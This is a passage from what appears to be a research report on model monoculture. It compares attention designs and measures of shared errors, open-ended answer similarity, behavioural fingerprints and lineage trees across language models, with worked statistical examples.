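Such choices can greatly change how much data a model stores for a prompt. According to Raschka, a million-token prompt takes about 10 GiB in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 27 GiB in Kimi K3. Raschka's figure for Meta's model implies 248 GiB, but it appears to count all 62 layers, 46 of which need to store only recent tokens. Counting just the layers that store the whole prompt gives 64 GiB, still more than six times DeepSeek's figure.

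Attention designs are also becoming more different, at least between the two developers with the fullest reports. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 matched on all four features used for the eight models: mixture of experts, full attention, latent storage and rotary encoding. Their successors match on only two, so the similarity between the two developers' models fell from 1.00 to 0.50.

Whether these models count as similar depends on the question. They are similar for someone worried about a flaw in learning from rewards or in predicting text one token at a time, but not for someone who wants to know whether labs are still exploring different ways to process long texts. A difference in attention that cuts costs may have little effect on the model's output.

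### Why open-weight developers may not represent the closed labs

Open-weight developers work under different constraints from the leading closed labs. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, and DeepSeek tested part of V4's software on Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. Developers with less computing power have more reason to look for more efficient attention mechanisms, which might explain some of the variety in the table. But closed labs also pay to serve long prompts to many users, so they may well have made similar changes to attention.

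Their models are also slightly less capable. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models, and Moonshot AI wrote that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The sheet could be missing the methods that explain this gap.

Openness could make developers more alike, because they can read each other's reports and reuse each other's code. Closed labs can use the same public techniques, but rivals can't read about their private ones. Two closed labs might therefore differ more than two open developers, or they might have independently found the same unpublished improvements.

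Of Epoch AI's five top developers, only OpenAI and Meta have a model in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have a different design. Some of gpt-oss-120b's layers use full attention, which would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Epoch AI's timing tests, but so would many other designs.

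## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

The closed labs disclose little about how they design their models, but anyone with access to the models can ask them the same questions and compare the answers. Mistakes are the most informative answers to compare, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models from different companies share many more mistakes than independent guessers would. It is less clear how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from the questions.

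### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time, and in a third of those cases they pick the same wrong option, which adds 1.3 percentage points. The models therefore agree on about 65.3% of the questions by chance.

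If they actually agree on 80%, the usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Two models that agree on 80% of questions would score 0.70 if each were 50% accurate, but −0.07 if each were 90% accurate, because chance alone would then produce agreement on 81% of questions.

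### Three ways to count shared mistakes

Error consistency applies this correction to the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, regardless of which wrong answers they give. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. Kim and colleagues take only the questions that both models get wrong and calculate how often the wrong answers match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts matching answers whether they are right or wrong and can also account for each model's confidence.

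These measures can give different results for which models are most alike. In the invented example below, all four models are 80% accurate on the same 100 four-option questions.

| | Models P and Q | Models R and S |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 76 |
| Only one right | 20 | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 12 |
| CAPA, without confidence | 0.42 | 0.42 |
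| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 25% |

P and Q fail together less often than R and S, but when they do, they always give the same wrong answer. R and S fail on mostly the same questions but usually give different wrong answers. CAPA gives both pairs the same score, and the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. Readers can calculate all three measures if a study publishes the four counts.

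The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁(o) is the probability model 1 gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The sum runs over all options, so c_obs is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities.

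Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that each have two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on them, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is a perfect 1. Their CAPA is only 0.21 because neither model is certain.

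A drawback of this sensitivity to confidence is that CAPA can rise because models have become more confident, even if none of their answers change. The more confident of these two models scores only 0.49 when compared with an exact copy of itself. When a lab doesn't provide probabilities, one can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, which produces the simpler version in the table.

Chance correction doesn't remove every effect of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the possible range of error consistency depends on how far apart the two accuracies are. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 60%, error consistency can't exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model fails on every question the stronger one gets wrong. CAPA without confidence can't exceed 0.17 in that case. Comparisons therefore work best between models of similar accuracy,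 on a test hard enough to produce errors. Two independent models with 98% accuracy would both be wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000, on average.

### More accurate models share more errors

Besides the 349 open-weight models, Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test had 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

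Kim and colleagues used regressions to find out which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, compared with about 7 among the open-weight models. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 14 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher among the open-weight models.

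Some pairs of models matched almost perfectly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Agreement this close seems more likely to come from a common origin or an error in the data than from similar training.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 open-weight models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. Error consistency and the version of CAPA without probabilities showed the same trend, so the models' growing confidence can't be the whole explanation.

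The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers used similar data for this fine-tuning. But they also found that these models are overconfident, which would raise CAPA by itself.

They also tested whether a different architecture reduces the overlap. They compared both Falcon3 Mamba, a state space model, and Falcon3's transformer version with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy.

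| Instruction-tuned models | CAPA with Llama | CAPA with Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that alternative architectures may not be enough to increase diversity. Yet the Mamba model was less than half as similar to the outside transformers as its sibling was, and the versions without instruction tuning showed a similar gap at lower scores. One Mamba model is too few to settle the question. Separate tests are also needed to establish whether shared errors indicate shared methods.

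The models in both studies, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are now far from the frontier, so the findings about which models are most alike are out of date. But the trend with accuracy may well have continued.

### Evidence from forecasts and science questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts and describes the models as a single oracle with noise. It contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

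The 0.77 is much less striking than it looks. As noted earlier, errors measured from the same outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated, and a simple case shows how strongly. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and write down random numbers between 0 and 1. If half the questions resolve as yes, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of the forecasts is 1/12. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then

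(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore score almost as high as the three AI models. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove this effect, because every question in each group would then have the same outcome.

The human baseline is also weak because it comes from a 2014 paper, not from the people who forecast these 568 questions on the website Metaculus. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual Metaculus forecasters. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. However, the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are older than the paper that tested them.

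*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat later models: GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its benchmark, SDE, has 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios, such as planning a chemical synthesis. In chemistry and physics, the scores of any two of the four models correlated above 0.8 across scenarios.

This means the models did well and badly on the same kinds of task, which doesn't necessarily mean they made the same mistakes. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.85 on planning syntheses and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. If the second task is harder, any competent solver would show the same pattern. The physics questions also cover only about seven scenarios, too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

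Song and colleagues report that all four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Their chart shows only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the models may have chosen different wrong answers. If each model independently failed on 30% of the questions, we would expect all four to fail together on only about 0.2 of the 22. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shared failures, but they could have occurred just because those four questions were especially hard.

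Song and colleagues think the shared weaknesses probably come from similar pretraining data, though they didn't test this. At least some of the weaknesses disappear with more computation. GPT-5 Pro, which cost 12 times as much to run as GPT-5, correctly answered nine very hard questions that all the other models got wrong.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

Differences in question difficulty make independent models look related. Suppose two models correctly answer every question in the easy half of a test and, independently, 60% of the hard half. Both are 80% accurate overall, as in the first example, but they now agree on 70.7% of questions by chance instead of 65.3%. The standard correction gives them a score of 0.15 even though their errors are independent on every question. With 70.7% as the baseline, the pair that agreed on 80% of questions would score 0.32, not 0.42.

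Tempting wrong options also raise agreement when both models are wrong. The 33% baseline for four-option questions assumes that the three wrong options are equally attractive. If one option attracts three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, two independent models will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the average on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right.

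A tempting wrong option can lead many models to make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) recalculates the similarities with a baseline that includes difficulty. Its statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each answer option, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the earlier study with Kim, so he is partly reassessing his own result.

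But the new baseline can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated any question the models all failed as a hard one. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models on Helm are really independent or all so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

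Goel and colleagues had tested the effect of difficulty in another way, by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was only slightly higher for the hardest questions. But CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely, so tempting wrong answers could still explain the similarity.

The right baseline depends on the comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict shared failures from inferred differences in how models generate text. It estimates chance agreement on each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. This works well for testing whether two labs' models are more alike than most, but it can't show whether the whole field is alike, because any mistake that every lab's model makes becomes part of the baseline. Testing that requires solvers from outside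 the field, such as people of similar ability answering the same questions.

Models can also appear similar because they favour certain positions in the list of options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options on a test taken by 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the answer letter rather than the question, and it came mainly from one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) deals with this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions to see how often they match by chance. Its comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models covered only 46 questions. In one pairing, the models shared only 12 errors, and their excess agreement was not statistically significant.

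### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer seem to make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong key, and two models are each right 95% of the time, independently. On average, both appear wrong on about 31 questions and give the same answer on 89% of those. If each model is right 70% of the time, the share falls to 40%, because most of their shared errors are real and their answers on those questions match only by chance.

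A few bad answer keys could therefore produce the finding that more accurate models share more errors, even if the models have nothing in common. This doesn't show that bad keys explain Kim's or Goel's result, but the problem gets worse as models improve. The best check is to have experts review the questions on which the strongest models all give the same "wrong" answer, and then recalculate the scores without the faulty questions. The 46-question study is a good candidate because all four models got six questions wrong, and the paper lists flawed questions as a possible reason.

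Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, check for shared errors without an answer key. They ask models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. This gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

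Leaked test questions can also distort the results. If two models saw the same questions and answers in training, those questions raise the similarity score, as the easy half of the test did in the earlier example. If a leaked answer was wrong, both models may repeat it. Questions written after the models were trained avoid this problem. For forecasts, researchers can ask about events that haven't happened yet.

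*The Oracle's Fingerprint* used questions that had already been resolved, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. To check for this, the paper flagged the questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence, which were 27% of the total. Without them the correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. The filter can miss questions that only one or two of the models had seen, but the result suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause of the correlation.

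### Why less correlated models may still fail together

The correlation between two models' errors is not the same as the share of questions on which both fail. Gorbett and colleagues use the formula

both wrong = e₁e₂ + r √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and r is 0.36, they fail together on 9.8% of questions. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it further, to 6.8%.

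Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company that buys a second model as a safeguard may therefore gain more from an accurate model than from one in a different family. Correlation is still the better measure of how alike the labs are, because the number of joint failures mostly falls when models improve.

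Correlated errors also limit what a group of models can achieve. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority vote didn't always pick a correct answer when one was available.

One can express this as an effective number of independent models, like the effective numbers for diversity. For n equally accurate models whose errors have an average correlation of r, a common formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By this formula, their average correlation would be about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more similar models could never raise the effective number above 2.3.

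## Comparing open-ended answers and identifying models by their style

Counting shared mistakes works only for questions with a right answer, but people also ask AI models for stories, slogans and advice. Some researchers score how alike different models' answers to these open-ended requests are, and others test whether a program can tell which model wrote an answer. The results seem to conflict, because models from rival companies often give very similar answers, yet a program choosing among five companies' models can identify the author about 97% of the time.

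### Scoring how alike the answers are

As with patent texts, researchers usually convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then compare answers by taking the cosine between their lists.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with a chatbot. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 models. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.81, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

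Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two models' answers doesn't show that the answers share an idea.

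Some of the effect remains, with between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scoring above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. A human baseline is still missing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

They also disputed the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers still showed little diversity. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and the river is also an old human metaphor.

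### A census of one-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for a single word and counting exact matches. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, up from 44 models and 31 prompts in the first versions, with eight answers per prompt from nearly every model. When the prompt was "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were oak. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that don't give the most common answer still tend to agree on an alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

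People's answers vary more than models' answers. In 20 categories with comparable data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the people were American students in about 2004, and they listed as many examples as they could instead of giving one. But a gap this large is unlikely to come only from the difference in procedure.

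Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given everyone else's:

surprisal = −log₂[(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all their answers + number of different answers)]

Suppose the other models gave 800 answers: 760 oaks, 30 maples and 10 pines. An answer of "oak" then scores −log₂(761/803), or 0.08 bits, and "maple" scores 4.7 bits. A model that says oak seven times and maple once averages 0.65 bits. The actual averages across all categories range from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

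The table shows the earliest and latest comparable models of six families in the census. Lower scores mean more conventional answers.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 1.63 | 3.8, 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.7, 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 (72B), 1.98 | 3.8 (2.4T), 1.20 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, 1.61 | V4-Pro, 1.81 |
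| Claude Opus | 4.1, 1.32 | 5.5, 1.35 |

The first four families became more conventional. Claude did too until Opus 4.5, but some later models moved away from the consensus, including Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98). GPT-5.6 Sol also moved away from the consensus (1.94), but GPT-6 Sol moved back towards it (1.37). Across all six families, Parikh found no clear trend after separating small models from flagships, so the results don't show that every lab's models are converging.

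The scores also depend heavily on post-training. DeepSeek's V3.2 descends from the same pretrained model as V3-0324 but scored twice as high, at 3.23. In three open model families with published intermediate versions, models moved most towards the common answers when developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on example responses. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this fine-tuning cut the score from 5.88 to 2.44, and later post-training only lowered it to 2.15. Part of the drop comes from the model learning to answer questions, and the pretrained models already ranked the common answer first in most categories.

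### Recognising a model by its answers

A behavioural fingerprint is a stable pattern in a model's outputs that identifies the model or its family. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

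They then removed parts of the text and retrained the classifier to find out what gave the models away.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold text and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

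Much of the difference between models is in word choice. GPT-4o tended to write "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often used "based on" and "according to". But the models could still be identified after their answers were translated, which removes the original words, or summarised, which removes most of the formatting, so the answers must also have differed in content.

Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to estimate which models are most alike. They trained it on all the models but one, then checked which model it chose for the left-out model's answers. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to GPT-4o. This shows which model in the group is most similar to Grok-2, but not how similar it is, because the classifier had to choose one of the models even if none was a close match.

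### Why models can be both similar and easy to tell apart

A classifier can tell two models apart even when their answers have a high similarity score, because the score averages over everything in an answer while the classifier can rely on one consistent difference. Suppose we describe each answer by 100 traits, scored +1 if present and −1 if absent, and two models match on 99 traits but always differ on the last. The cosine similarity between their answers is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, so they look almost identical, but a classifier that uses the last trait will identify the model correctly every time.

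Real models rarely have one clue that identifies them perfectly, but combining many weak clues works nearly as well. If nine independent clues each identify the correct model out of two 80% of the time, a majority vote is correct 98% of the time. The census also has some strong clues. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, although it gave the most common answer in 59% of cases overall.

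High identification accuracy is poor evidence that labs use different methods. Sun and colleagues' classifier could distinguish a pretrained Qwen model from its post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy, about as well as it distinguished the five companies' models. When given an answer from one of four sizes of Qwen2.5, it identified the right size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though models in one family usually share much of their training. For someone worried about a monoculture, how similar the answers are matters more than whether a classifier can tell them apart.

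### Building family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from genetics. Biologists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. PhyloLM treats the start of a text as the gene and a model's continuation as the variant. It gives every model 128 unfinished lines from mathematics or coding datasets, asks for 32 continuations of each, and compares their first four characters. The similarity of two models is

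S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P₁(a|g) is how often model 1 continues text g with a, and each sum runs over all texts and continuations. The distance is −ln S. Suppose there is only one text, which the first model continues with "numb" 75% of the time and "two " 25% of the time, while the second does the reverse. Then S = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and the distance is 0.51.

The neighbour-joining algorithm turns the distances into a tree by repeatedly connecting branches that are close to each other relative to everything else. Yax and colleagues tested this on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. With the mathematics texts, the tree matched the documented one exactly. Five models can form 105 rooted trees, so the match is unlikely to be luck. With the coding texts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place.

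This small test used models that descend from one another, but the algorithm will draw a tree even for models that don't. OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model ended up close together, probably because their developers all used versions of the same web archive. As *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out, PhyloLM also puts every model at the tip of a branch, so the tree can't show which model came from which.

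A later test was less favourable to PhyloLM. *Spanner* (2026) compared it with a distance based on model weights on 87 Qwen models, scoring how well each set of distances fits a tree from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Within documented lineages, PhyloLM scored 0.266 and the weight-based distance 0.032. However, outsiders can't use the weight-based distance on closed models.

Most closed models are available only through a chat interface, which adds hidden markers to the prompt, so the models PhyloLM compares aren't all continuing the same text. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used a method better suited to chat models. He asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten requests, such as a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. He compared how often each model gave each answer using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance used earlier for research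 topics.

The most similar model belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Assigning families this way would misplace about two in five models. The method is better at checking whether a service provides the model it advertises. Using all 40 combinations of request and language, Bruckner could set a threshold at which 7.3% of genuine models failed the check and 7.3% of impostors passed. He also found a flagship sold under a proprietary brand whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. If the two are the same model, a survey that counts brands would count it twice.

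Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because their first response isn't visible. His fingerprints therefore don't cover some of the strongest models.

### Comparing answers with file compression

The measures so far compare words or meanings. Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to estimate how differently two models produce their answers. They used compression software, which saves space by reusing patterns. If two answers are built in similar ways, compressing them together should save more space than compressing them separately. The distance between answers x and y is

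(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)]

where C is the compressed size. If one answer compresses to 400 bytes, the other to 500, and both together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6.

This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain. To remove those effects, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and recalculated the distances. In English text a byte is usually one character, so shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys their order. A regression across all pairs of models then predicts the original distance from the shuffled one. The diversity score is the original distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over 100 open-ended requests. Two pairs of models with almost the same original distance, 0.675 and 0.678, scored −0.047 and +0.013. The first pair was more alike than length and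 characters would predict, and the second pair was less alike.

Tieman and Markou calculated this score for all 703 pairs of 38 models. They then tested whether pairs with higher scores were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after correcting for chance agreement. They used a partial correlation to remove the influence of the difference in meaning between the models' answers, the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies.

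The average partial correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. The relationship is modest, since squaring the average gives about 5% as the share of variation in shared errors that the score explains after the other variables are accounted for. When Tieman and Markou measured meaning with two stronger embedding models, the correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106.

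The result depends on the shuffling step. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors, not fewer. Tieman and Markou suggest that models can share vocabulary and formatting habits for reasons unrelated to how they solve problems.

The score may still have practical value. Groups of five models chosen for high diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

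Tieman and Markou caution that they infer the score from outputs and do not identify what produced those outputs. A difference could come from the weights, post-training, the prompt, the sampling settings or some combination. Shuffling characters breaks up words, so the correction doesn't remove differences in word choice. The score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with difference in meaning, which suggests it captures much of the same thing. The score can help someone choose models that fail separately, but isn't evidence that two labs train their models differently.

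### How much the results depend on the test

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers a lot. In the census, diamond made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when Parikh asked for "a precious stone". Asking for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts designed to produce more original metaphors. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It nearly tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity across all the models' answers, from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The differences between the labs' models grew much less than the variety within each model, and by one measure they didn't grow at all.

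One remedy is to use many versions of each prompt and count specific ideas. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked about solutions to climate change in 64 ways and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They argue that an overall similarity score doesn't show which ideas have disappeared.

Sampling settings also affect diversity scores. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and at zero it should nearly always pick the most likely one. In the census, setting the temperature to zero lowered the score of WizardLM-2, a model with unusually varied answers, from 3.04 bits to 0.94. But 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting, including those for all Claude models and every GPT model since GPT-5, so researchers who request the same temperature from every lab may not get it. Sampling seems to affect model identification less. Sun and colleagues'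 classifier was at most 59.6% accurate at telling which of two sampling methods had produced an answer from the same Llama model, where guessing gives 50%.

Reasoning settings can make models look more alike. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average census score was 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

The choice of embedding model is another source of error, because embeddings reflect style as well as content. In a pilot for the census, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored as the most unusual model on an embedding-based measure because of its long answers and formatting, though its one-word answers were more conventional than most models'.

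System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, are harder to check. Parikh used none, while Bruckner used one that told the models to answer in one word. Consumer apps usually add long instructions about tone and format, so two models could be more or less alike in their apps than in these tests. A company can also rewrite those instructions at any time, which could change its model's fingerprint without any change in training.

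## Testing whether similar models come from similar methods

Similar outputs are only weak evidence that two labs use the same methods, because the similarity can have several other causes. Researchers can separate some of these causes by training models that differ in just one respect. Such experiments suggest that training data shapes a model's behaviour at least as much as architecture does, but nearly all of them used small models.

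### Possible causes of similarity

Two models can give the same answers even if their labs use different architectures and training procedures. The answers may be right, which is why the error studies look at mistakes. The models may also have learned from the same web pages, or from example answers that both labs bought from the same supplier. One lab may have trained its model on the other's outputs, or both may have tuned their models to the same public benchmarks.

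The reverse also happens. A lab could run identical code on two different collections of text and get two models that behave differently.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems from four families of models and found that the models erred in almost the same directions. It attributes this to the web text that all four learned from, reasoning that their training differs in essentially every other respect. Outsiders can't check whether their training differs this much, since at least one of the four, Claude, is a closed model. Shared web text is a plausible explanation, but similar post-training could have the same effect.

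Similar models are stronger evidence of a shared method when different methods rarely produce similar models. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that two labs use the same method. If labs with the same method produce similar models 90% of the time, and labs with different methods do so 70% of the time, finding a similarity raises the chance to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If different methods produced similar models only 10% of the time, the same finding would raise it to 90%.

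### Calibrating a measure on open models

To estimate such rates, researchers need models whose training they control or at least know. They change one factor, such as the training text, keep everything else the same, and see how much each measure of similarity falls. Because models trained by the same method still differ, they also train the same model several times with different random seeds. The seeds set the network's starting values and often the order of its data.

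The results might look like this invented example:

| What differs between the two models | Shared mistakes | Similarity of internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Architecture | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Training text | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Here, a low score for shared mistakes would suggest different training text, and a low score for internal activations would suggest a different architecture. Real labs differ in several ways at once, so researchers would also need to test combinations of differences.

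Few models are open enough for this test. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied OLMo and Apertus partly because their developers disclose the training data and release a version of the model after each stage of post-training. OLMo 3 7B is especially useful because its developers post-trained one pretrained model in three ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with reinforcement learning alone. Any differences between the three resulting models must come from post-training.

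*Double Trouble* (2026) shows why the seed baseline matters. It compared models trained only on English with models that also learned one of eight other languages. Learning a second language changed how a model represented English text more than changing the seed did, even when both models had seen the same English documents.

### Data against architecture

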